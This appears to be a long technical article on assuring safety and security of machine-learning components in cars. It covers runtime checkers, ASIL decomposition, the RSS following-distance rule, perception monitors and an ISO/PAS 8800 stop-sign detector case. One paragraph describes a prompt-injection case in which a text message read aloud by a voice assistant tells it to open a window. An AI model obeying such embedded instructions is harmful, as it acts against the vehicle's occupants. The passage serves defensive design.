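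Developers can automate part of the search for such paths. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the messages from a program's source code. A rule-based validator then checks that each message exists in the car's catalogue and stays within its permitted range. Other rules check a model of the network, including which protocols two components may use. If the language model overlooks a message, the validator can't check it, so the method can find a forbidden path but can't show that none exists. Engineers still have to review the wiring, the gateway settings and the remote services.

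### Malicious input

The 1 in 4.3 billion figure applies only to random damage. An attacker who knows the message format can calculate the correct checksum for a forged message, and the receiver will accept it every time. *Large-Block Modular Addition Checksum Algorithms* calls checksums "inherently insecure" and limits their purpose to detecting non-malicious corruption. To protect against forgery, the sender must use a secret key to calculate a code for each message. The code must also cover a counter or time value so that an attacker cannot replay an old message. AUTOSAR lists authenticity and integrity among its main requirements and makes protection against old data optional.

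The first and third sub-claims must therefore hold against a deliberate attacker, which fault injection alone cannot show. The evidence comes from work under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Developers identify what an attacker could harm, trace the possible attack paths, rate their feasibility and impact, including injury, and choose countermeasures. They must also watch for new weaknesses after the car is on sale. The safety case can refer to this work, but the safety and security teams need to use the same list of attack paths. Otherwise, the security team might accept a diagnostic port as low risk when an attacker could use it to rewrite the permission check.

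Attackers can also exploit a language model without forging a message. If the assistant reads a text message aloud, the text may contain an instruction to open a window, and the model may follow it. Secret keys do not prevent this, because the request comes from the genuine assistant. The permission check still applies its limits, since it does not rely on the model behaving correctly. But an attacker can choose the moment and send the same text to thousands of cars at once, so the developers cannot support the fourth sub-claim by arguing that the assistant rarely makes such a request by mistake.

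## Putting a safety-rated checker around a learned component

The permission check can simply refuse a request from the voice assistant, because a tailgate that stays shut harms nobody. But a learned component that drives the car sends a new steering or braking command many times a second, and when a checker rejects one, something else has to control the car. In the usual design, therefore, the learned component proposes an action, a simpler conventional checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. Engineers can specify and verify the checker and the fallback with ordinary methods, so the safety argument can rest on them instead of on the network.

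### The Simplex architecture

The design goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) aimed to let factories and defence systems replace software without shutting down. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. But copies share their design errors, and voting makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them. If they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings down the system.

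Sha and colleagues instead let the programs differ, as long as each one keeps the machine within its safety limits. They compare this to an oxygen mask, which is very different from a pressurised cabin but also keeps passengers alive. A new controller runs the machine, and a trusted controller takes over if the machine leaves its normal range. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

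The fallback can be much less capable than the component it replaces. One example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) is a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

The checker must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) uses the term "recoverable" for states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits from then on. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so at 10 metres from a wall its state is no longer recoverable, although it has not yet hit the wall.

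The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the operating system crashes the checker or the fallback, the system loses that protection. The checker and the fallback therefore need a partition of their own, such as the safety island.

Switching off is not always a safe fallback. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that ISO 26262 tacitly assumes a vehicle reaches a safe state when a faulty function switches off. That doesn't hold for a car without an attentive driver, which must keep steering and braking until it has stopped somewhere suitable, so its fallback is a driving function that needs its own rating and evidence.

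### Splitting an ASIL between two elements

ISO 26262 calls the division of a safety requirement between redundant elements ASIL decomposition. A table from the software maker No Magic includes these permitted splits:

| Original rating | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D) |
| ASIL C | C(C) + QM(C), B(C) + A(C) |

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the two parts always add up to the original rating. This is only a memory aid, since the levels are not probabilities. The letter in brackets records the original rating, which still matters after the split. Decomposition deals with systematic errors, so the targets for random hardware failures remain those of ASIL D, as *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) emphasises. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, reports that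 companies have not always applied the method as intended.

A safety requirement can be split between two elements only if each can satisfy the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Two ASIL B elements can replace one ASIL D element because a mistake missed during the development of one should not also be present in the other. If a single cause can defeat both, the split reduces the rigour applied to each element without adding a second safeguard. In that case, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

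Favaro and Piovesan consider an electric motor that is dangerous if it starts by itself above a certain vehicle speed. The function is rated ASIL D. They first considered running a QM application and an ASIL D speed check on one processor, but the two would have shared the operating system, firmware and memory. They then moved the check to a small programmable chip that disables the motor above the speed limit. The chip has its own clock and power supply, contains no software, and cost about a tenth as much as a full microcontroller. The application could then be QM(D). They rejected a B(D) + B(D) split because two processors with separately designed software would have been far too expensive.

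A neural network could replace the motor application without changing this argument. For learned components, D(D) + QM(D) is the most attractive split because it leaves the network without an ASIL, whereas B(D) + B(D) would require an ASIL B network. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no way other than decomposition to lower a learned component's ASIL after the hazard analysis.

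The split is easy to get wrong. *Taming Silent Failures* suggests pairing a hard-to-verify AI component in an ASIL D function with a monitor rated, for example, ASIL B. By the table, the AI component would then still have to meet ASIL B, and it could be QM only if the monitor were ASIL D. The monitor would also have to prevent the hazard by itself, so one that catches most of the network's errors is useful but does not satisfy the original requirement.

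### A worked checker: the following distance

A checker can fully enforce a safe distance from the car ahead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives a formula for this distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes RSS more as a way to break safety down into conditions that a computer can check than as a method of driving.

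The formula assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The minimum distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

where

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car,
- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time,
- b is the braking that the rear car is sure to achieve afterwards, and
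- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s²:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Response time at the original speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
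| Braking from 21 m/s to a stop | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 |
| Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Minimum distance | | 40.4 |

At 20 m/s this is a gap of about two seconds. In each cycle, the checker computes *d* from the two speeds and compares it with the measured gap. If the gap is larger, the checker passes the planner's command through. Otherwise the car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

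Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car in front. The following car starts at a safe distance. When the gap first becomes too small, it is only just below the minimum, so the car still has room to respond. It then either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision, and the same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small again. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it also holds for a learned planner.

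The minimum gap depends on the assumptions about braking. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the minimum rises to 45 metres. If the rear car achieves only 3 m/s² on a wet road while the front car still brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum is 59 metres. Developers could treat the front car as stationary, but the rear car would then need 65 metres and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what each driver may expect of the others.

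The response time has to cover everything between the event and the braking. If the sensors need 100 milliseconds, the computation 50 and the brakes 200 to build up pressure, they use 350 of the 500 milliseconds. The checker also needs a margin for measurement errors. If the sensor can overestimate the front car's speed by 0.5 m/s and the gap by 1 metre, the checker should assume a front-car speed of 19.5 m/s and add 1 metre to the required gap, which raises the minimum to 42.6 metres.

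### Checking perception

The RSS checker doesn't verify the gap to the car ahead, which it receives as an input. If that input comes from the same network that supplies the planner, and the network fails to detect the car, the checker treats the road as empty and approves the command. A planner is easy to check because a rule can compare its command with the situation, but a perception checker must determine the situation.

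A safety-rated checker can use a different sensor from the learned component and perform a simpler task. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a conventional lidar program that detects whether something is in the way without identifying it. Earlier work showed that the program is certain to detect an object of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. This sets a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. With invented values of 0.01 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, the program detects anything at least 0.7 metres tall up to 50 metres away. A car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 65 km/h.

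In simulated tests with a parked obstacle in the car's lane, Bansal and colleagues made the learned driving system miss the obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. The car crashed in all ten runs without the lidar checker and stopped in time in all ten with it. The checker's guarantee holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

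Separate channels help only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose the camera network and the lidar program each miss one object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both miss one object in a million. If the lidar program also misses a tenth of the objects that the camera network misses, for example because of heavy rain, both miss one object in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Two networks that share a camera are worse still, because a damaged image can cause errors in both, as *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) notes.

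Bansal and colleagues also let the checker use one output of the learned system, its estimate of the lane boundaries, so that the car brakes less for objects beside its lane. They allow this only for outputs that are neither upstream nor downstream of the obstacle detector. A fault in a shared upstream step, such as image processing, could disable both the detector and the checker. If the lane estimate and the obstacle detector fail together, the checker protects less than one that ignores the lanes. When each fault has a 50 percent chance of spreading along each path, their formulas give a 75 percent chance of a system failure without a checker, 50 percent with a checker that ignores the lanes and 62.5 percent with one that uses them.

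Their definition of independence is weaker than the one in ISO 26262, because it requires only that faults not pass from one function to the other. In their test system, one network produces both the lane estimate and the obstacle list from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or a training error could corrupt both at once. Developers would have to rule out such common causes before claiming an ASIL decomposition.

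A checker can also look for physically implausible outputs. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang present FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), which turns written rules into small monitoring programs. They tested it on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames.

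The test had 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule without signaling it in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 percent. In one of these, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking cannot suddenly vanish. The monitor used less than 0.1 percent of the processor time that the detector needed.

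With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 99 percent. Yang and Wang also counted failures using the same rule the monitor enforces, which favours the monitor. In the two cases it missed, the detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. Yang and Wang propose a rule against classifying a pedestrian as a statue, but their formula uses the object's true identity, which isn't available to a monitor in a real car. A monitor that checks only the detector's output would also miss any pedestrian the detector never reports. The FAME results are therefore good evidence that simple rules catch unstable detections, but they do little to show that such rules can replace a second sensor.

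Other monitors estimate whether an image differs from the training data or whether the network is uncertain. Their warnings can be useful, but both Bansal and colleagues and Yang and Wang point out that these monitors offer no firm guarantee. The network was confident when it misjudged the statue, which shows why a network's own confidence is a poor safeguard. These monitors can reasonably be used to make the system more cautious. For example, the junction could treat the crossing as occupied when the camera image looks unfamiliar.

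### False alarms as a hazard

A checker that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle can cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the second 25 metres behind the first. The checker in the first car mistakes a metal plate on the road for an obstacle and brakes at 6 m/s². If the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the second car still hits the first with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

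The checker could instead brake gently, at 2 m/s², for one second while it confirms the obstacle. If the alarm is false, the gap shrinks by less than 3 metres and nobody is hurt. But if the obstacle is real, the car needs 94 metres to stop instead of 75, so the developers have to extend the detection range or lower the car's maximum speed.

Even rare false alarms can cause more crashes than a checker prevents. If a checker prevented one crash in every 100,000 hours but made one false emergency stop in every 1,000 hours, and one false stop in 50 led to a rear-end collision, it would cause two crashes for each one it prevented. The hazard analysis therefore has to include unintended braking, and the checker needs a requirement to avoid it as well as a requirement to brake.

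The available experiments are too small to establish such rates. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent of scenarios. Bansal and colleagues also tested an obstacle in the neighbouring lane, which the car could safely pass. The car completed all ten runs without a checker, seven when the checker used the lane estimate, and only one with the basic lidar checker, because of unnecessary braking.

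How the system combines its channels also affects false alarms. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, the car misses fewer obstacles but brakes for false alarms from both. If both channels must agree, it brakes for fewer false alarms but misses more obstacles. A majority vote among three independent channels can reduce both kinds of error. If each channel misses one object in 1,000, the majority misses about three in a million. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* recommends at least three channels for this purpose. Two are enough at the junction, because a false alarm there only delays the cars.

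### The dispute over end-to-end driving networks

The Waterloo researchers advised against end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Developers who use such networks disagree about whether an explicit layer of rules is also necessary.

In the RSS paper, Mobileye argued for explicit rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered it naive to demonstrate safety by accumulating test miles, because the distance needed would be enormous and any change to the driving software would mean starting the tests again. They also argued that if a self-driving car kills someone, people need to know why. If the car follows written rules, people can check which rule applied and which measurements it used.

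Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) take the approach of validating the whole system in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They work at the University of Warwick and at Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software. In their view, developers cannot justify such a system by standards alone, because validated standards for it don't yet exist. They add that developers cannot test every situation, so many of the safety arguments have to be statistical.

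They propose a broader safety case that covers requirements, testing and the period after the car goes on sale. For each phase, developers examine six groups of factors, including people, methods, measurements and the environment. Developers also write down possible objections to their own claims, called defeaters, such as the objection that the test routes contained too few cyclists at night. They must either refute each objection or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This makes gaps easier to find, but the strength of the case is still limited by the evidence about the whole network.

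The two approaches are compatible, because a developer can put rules around an end-to-end network and include the results in the broader safety case. Bansal and colleagues put rules around an end-to-end network in their crash tests. The network could not take instructions from the checker, so the checker could respond to an obstacle in the lane only by stopping the car. In a separate simulation with a planner that accepted the obstacle's position as a constraint, the car found a way past and completed 29 of 39 runs. Developers who want both an end-to-end network and a checker should therefore design the network to accept such constraints from the start.

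The objections to a rule layer are also serious. It covers only the hazards its designers thought of, and it needs its own sensors and perception. If those are worse than the network's, it may override a correct decision. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) adds that RSS proofs depend on other road users following certain rules. A developer could reasonably conclude that a poor rule layer does more harm than good.

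The case for a rule layer is stronger for hazards with a clear rule and a reliable measurement, such as running into the car ahead. When developers retrain the network, the rule layer's guarantee still holds as long as the checker and its inputs stay the same, whereas evidence about the whole network may no longer apply. Neither the following-distance rule nor the lidar guarantee covers a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. With either approach, developers have to show that the network itself detects people well enough in such cases.

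## Building a safety argument for the learned component itself

When no checker or second channel can make up for a network's mistakes, the developers have to set safety requirements for the network itself and show that it meets them. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a lifecycle for this work. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, follows a camera-based stop sign detector through most of that lifecycle. The self-driving car is illustrative, and Hawkins describes one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times.

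### The lifecycle and its work products

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), the final draft of ISO/PAS 8800, deals with the safety argument before it turns to requirements, design, data and testing. Developers who outline the argument first know what evidence they will need. Each phase then produces "work products", the documents, data sets and software that an assessor can inspect:

| Phase | Work products | In the stop-sign example |
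|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Definition of the permitted inputs; AI safety requirements; known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them | Roads, weather and image format; three requirements for stop signs |
| Design | Architecture; development process; trained component | Requirements for the model; a trained detector |
| Data | Data lifecycle; data requirements; safety analysis of the data; evidence from each step | Five data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification |
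| Verification and validation | Verification report; integrated system; validation report | Tests of the detector, including tests in simulated haze |

Hawkins's example ends with tests of the detector by itself, before any tests in the vehicle. The phases also feed back into each other. If the detector can't meet its requirements in thick fog, its developers report this to the vehicle team, which may then limit the car to lighter fog.

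### From missed signs to requirements

The vehicle's safety analysis determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure, so suppose that the car may miss one sign in 10,000 miles and passes 50 in every 1,000. It may then miss one sign in 500. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the detector does not have to be right every time. From the frame rate, the braking distance and the number of detections the car needs before it acts, Hawkins derives three requirements:

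1. The detector finds a stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no stop sign, the detector must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
3. The detected position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

False detections matter because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. A sign's position is also important, since the sign may apply only to traffic on another road.

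The second requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that the detector must be right in more than 99 percent of frames without a sign, or that a false detection counts only if the detector's confidence is above 99 percent. On the first reading, a detector that processes 30 frames a second could report a false stop sign about every three seconds, and later software would have to filter these out. Testers need to know which reading applies before they can decide whether the detector has passed.

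A detector could meet the first requirement and still be dangerous. Because errors in successive frames of the same sign are correlated, it might recognise 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and miss the twentieth in every frame. The score also depends on whether developers count rejected images. In Hawkins's design, conventional software discards images that are too dark or too noisy before they reach the network. If it discards a tenth of the frames and the developers don't count them, a detector that scores 95 percent gives the car a correct result in only 85.5 percent of all frames.

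Engineers must next translate these requirements into something they can measure on a set of images. Hawkins uses mean average precision, a common score for detectors, and requires at least 0.90 for stop signs. A second machine-learning requirement extends this minimum to four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it.

### Why a score of 0.90 does not establish 95 percent

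A detector gives each box it draws around a possible sign a confidence value, and the car ignores boxes below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds, but usually lowers precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. Average precision combines the two over all thresholds:

average precision = ∫ p(r) dr, from r = 0 to r = 1

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The mean is taken over several classes of object, and often over several standards for how well a box must fit. Two invented detectors show what the score can hide:

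| Detector | Average precision | Signs found |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 90 percent of the signs without any false boxes, and never finds the rest | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 90 percent |
| Finds every sign, but one in ten of its boxes is false at every threshold | 1 × 0.90 = 0.90 | 100 percent |

Both meet the limit, but the first fails the 95 percent requirement. Because precision cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector finds at least 90 percent of the signs at its lowest threshold. The car will use a higher threshold and may find fewer. Raising the limit to 0.95 would not solve this, because the score would still cover all thresholds and the car uses only one.

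The score is even less informative about position. It is based on intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a square sign 0.8 metres wide appears 10 pixels wide at a distance of 80 metres, and the detector draws a box 9 pixels wide and 9 high inside the true one. The intersection over union is 81/100 = 0.81, well above the 0.5 that many tests accept. But if the car calculates distance from the width of the box, it places the sign 89 metres away, an error of 9 metres where the requirement allows 1.2.

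Hawkins recognises that the developers must justify the limit, and proposes showing that a box bad enough to fail the score would also break the distance requirement. But the argument needs every box that breaks the distance requirement to fail the score, and the 9-pixel box breaks the requirement but passes.

Hawkins describes the limit as an acceptable trade-off between the three requirements, but a well-placed box around one sign does not make up for missing another. Much of the BSI example is based on the University of York method, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which warns that relying too heavily on one measure can produce systems that pass their tests and still behave in unintended ways. It would be safer to keep separate limits for missed signs, false signs and position error in metres, and to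 measure all three at the threshold the car will use.

### Data requirements

The data requirements follow from the requirements for the model. Hawkins gives five examples:

- The images represent what the car's own camera will see.
- All the signs are ones found on UK roads.
- Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it.
- Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples.
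- The samples include each viable combination of the listed conditions.

The last requirement is hard to meet. The conditions form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, there are 74,304 cells to fill, but the data set has only about 52,000 images. Even if every image fell into a different cell, 30 percent of the cells would be empty. Because the requirement covers only "viable" combinations, developers can leave out impossible ones, but they then have to list these and give reasons. One image per cell would also be far too few to estimate an error rate.

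Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations in a similar example and accept that full coverage is impossible for most practical systems. They ask developers to show which combinations are missing and why their absence does not matter. Covering every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with a half-hidden sign, might be more realistic. There are 183 such pairs for each class, or 7,869 for all 43 classes, and one image covers 15 pairs. This target would not require images that combine fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, so developers would still have to add the most dangerous larger combinations by hand.

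The images may also be less varied than their number suggests. Hawkins does not name the data set, but its size, origin and 43 classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *DARTS* (2018), a study of attacks on sign recognition, puts the benchmark at 51,839 images, 39,209 of them for training. According to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023), the training images come in tracks of 30 pictures of a single sign, so they show at most about 1,300 different signs. Hawkins sets aside a fifth of the images in each class for internal testing. If the developers choose these images at random, the test will include signs the detector has already seen in training, so they should set aside whole tracks instead.

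If this is the data set, it also suits a different task, naming a sign that someone has already found. The benchmark consists of small patches cut out of traffic scenes, according to *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021). Such patches can't show whether a detector finds a sign in a full road image, or how far away it places the sign. A separate German benchmark for detection has full images, but only 900 of them, according to *SMDDFNet* (2025).

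### German roads and synthetic rain

To meet the requirement for UK signs, the developers in the example remove German signs that UK roads don't have. The remaining images are relevant, but some UK signs are still missing. Even for Germany, 43 classes cover only some of the signs, since *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a set of computer-generated images, has 211 classes. The developers also merge several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the class sizes, although the requirement is for equal numbers of each sign.

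These gaps matter less for stop signs, because both countries use a red octagon with the word "STOP". The surroundings differ more: British signs usually stand on the left of the road, and a detector trained in Germany might mistake British shopfronts and advertisements for stop signs because it was not trained on them. The German images are therefore stronger evidence that the detector finds stop signs than that it avoids false detections. Running it on a few hundred miles of British road without stop signs would be a useful test for false detections.

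The data set also has too few images of heavy rain. The developers add synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and a simple formula for fog, and people check a random sample. The reviewers can tell whether an image looks realistic, but not whether the network reacts to it as it would to real rain. The network may learn to recognise signs through the particular streaks and blur that the generator produces. If the same generator also produces the verification images, the test will not reveal this problem.

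In a case study of battery software, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) says that developers who use synthetic data must validate the whole generation process and compare its results with real data. For the stop-sign detector, the developers could photograph the same signs in dry weather and in heavy rain, add synthetic rain to the dry images, and compare how well the detector performs on the synthetic and real rain images. If it finds 96 percent of the signs in synthetic rain but only 88 percent in real rain, the synthetic images are not valid evidence that it meets the 95 percent requirement.

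### Choosing and verifying the model

Hawkins chooses YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used type of detection network. Training starts from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck, which saves time and computing power. However, the truck's training images also influence the new detector, and nobody has checked them against the five data requirements. For example, a truck's camera probably sits higher than a car's. The developers need either records of the earlier data or enough tests of the final detector to make up for not having those records.

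The developers train many candidate models, discard those that fail on the internal test data, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They record their reasons in a development log. The chosen model's score is usually partly due to luck, so its result on the internal test data is likely to slightly overstate its performance. The developers must therefore verify it on data that they didn't use to train or select the models.

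People who did not work on the model assemble these data. They add extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The developers never see the images. If they did, they could fix individual failures without fixing the weakness that caused them.

One of the tests uses DeepCert, a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It mixes each pixel with a uniform haze colour:

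new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour

ε is the proportion of haze in each pixel, from 0 (the original image) to 1 (only haze). DeepCert searches for the lowest ε at which the network gives a wrong answer. Hawkins reports that the chosen detector keeps its score of 0.90 up to ε = 0.5.

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In fog of uniform density, the haze level at distance *d* is roughly 1 − e^(−3*d*/*V*), where *V* is the visibility, here the distance at which fog reduces contrast to 5 percent. A sign 80 metres away reaches a haze level of 0.5 when the visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly thin fog. When the visibility is 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is 0.91 and falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 31 metres to stop. The haze result therefore supports the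 requirement in light fog but not in the "high" fog on Hawkins's list.

In the published DeepCert experiment, Paterson and colleagues measured how often networks correctly classified small cropped images of seven speed-limit signs. The haze curve in the BSI example may come from that experiment, because one of its networks is called 3B and Hawkins's chosen detector is "Model 3b". If so, the curve doesn't show mean average precision or any result for stop signs.

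Paterson and colleagues also found that haze hardly affected the results for one speed limit, but only because the networks assigned a blank image to that class too. DeepCert can also prove that a network withstands every haze level up to a limit, whereas a test covers only the levels tried. The researchers applied such proofs to 30 images and to their two simplest networks, which were only 82 and 85 percent accurate.

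Hawkins also sets the goal that the detector should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze test cannot show that the detector meets this goal, because the example includes no measurements of human drivers.

### How AMLAS connects the evidence

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a ready-made tree of claims that developers complete with their own requirements and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian emergency braking system and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

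For the stop-sign detector, the main claims would be:

- The detector meets the three requirements from the vehicle's safety analysis, in the stated environment.
  - The trained model meets them.
    - The machine-learning requirements correctly translate the three vehicle requirements.
    - The model meets the machine-learning requirements.
  - The detector still meets them in the vehicle.
    - It passes integration tests in realistic driving scenarios.
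    - It continues to meet them in service, and the car detects its errors and responds safely.

The 0.90 limit fails at the claim about correct translation. Every test result could be accurate and the top claim would still lack support.

AMLAS attaches the arguments about data and training to the claim that the model meets its requirements, at "assurance claim points", which mark where the safety argument needs a further reason for confidence. They are not branches of this tree, because good data cannot guarantee a good model. The data argument is that the data requirements are sufficient and that all three data sets meet them. The training argument is that the developers chose a suitable type of model, settings and process. If the synthetic rain proves unrealistic, the data argument fails for the verification images as well. The test results for rain then lose their value, and the top claim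 no longer holds for rainy roads.

Some claims in the AMLAS patterns must be supported elsewhere. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle team has set the right requirements, and the vehicle's safety case must show that they are right. AMLAS also requires evidence that the test computer represents the one in the car, but does not develop that argument.

AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error. ISO/PAS 8800 suits a detector better than a language model because it has only a few short sections on value alignment, as *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) points out.

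### What stays with ISO 26262

Hawkins's argument covers only the detector's functional insufficiencies. Hawkins assumes other engineers deal with hardware faults and with errors in the platform that runs the model. According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the AI system as a whole and the trained model, while ISO 26262 applies to the complete vehicle function and all conventional parts, including conventional software inside the AI system. The software that rejects dark images therefore needs ordinary ISO 26262 evidence.

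Skoglund and colleagues use the example of a neural network that estimates the charge of a car battery. If the estimate is too low, the battery can be overcharged and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment. They took the list of sensor faults in ISO 26262, such as readings that are stuck, shifted or out of range, and assigned the measures against them either to a conventional monitor or to the network. Established test methods cover the measures assigned to the monitor, but those assigned to the network also need the methods from ISO/PAS 8800.

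Hardware faults can change a model in ways that its development records don't show. In the usual 32-bit format, one flipped bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Error-correcting memory and regular checksums of the stored weights protect against such changes. The argument for the platform also covers timing. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a position that arrives this late and isn't corrected for the delay violates the 1.2-metre requirement.

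The safety argument also needs evidence that the model still works after it is converted for the car's chip. Developers usually train with 16- or 32-bit numbers, but the chip may calculate with 8-bit numbers to save time and energy. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format with 255 evenly spaced values rounds every weight closer to zero than about 0.004 to zero. Together, many such small changes can move a sign's detection score from just above the threshold to just below it. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to evaluate differences between the development and target computers. The simplest way is to run all the verification images again on the target chip and compare the results image by image. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because the converted model could miss the same number of signs as the original but different ones.

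The converter is one of several tools that can introduce errors. Under ISO 26262, developers judge whether a tool could cause or overlook a fault, and how likely they are to notice if it does. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers tools that support AI. Tests on the target chip would reveal most serious converter errors, but an error in the labelling tool is harder to find. If the tool shifts every box by five pixels, the training and verification labels are wrong in the same way, and the detector scores well for repeating the error.

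### Doubts about the evidence

An assessor can have a complete set of work products and still not know how far to trust the safety argument. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argued that published processes and structured arguments had not yet defined detailed criteria for the evidence they require. The stop-sign example has this problem, with evidence for every step but no rule for deciding whether 52,000 German images are good enough.

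Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, add that collecting work products does not by itself produce a sound argument. In their experience, many car developers write the argument only at the end, when it is likely to be fitted to the available evidence. Requirements can also be incomplete from the start. Hawkins's list of conditions omits snow, motion blur and dirt on the lens, so a detector could pass tests under every listed condition and still fail on a snowy road. Hawkins presents the list as simplified, but a list used in a real project can also have gaps that nobody has noticed.

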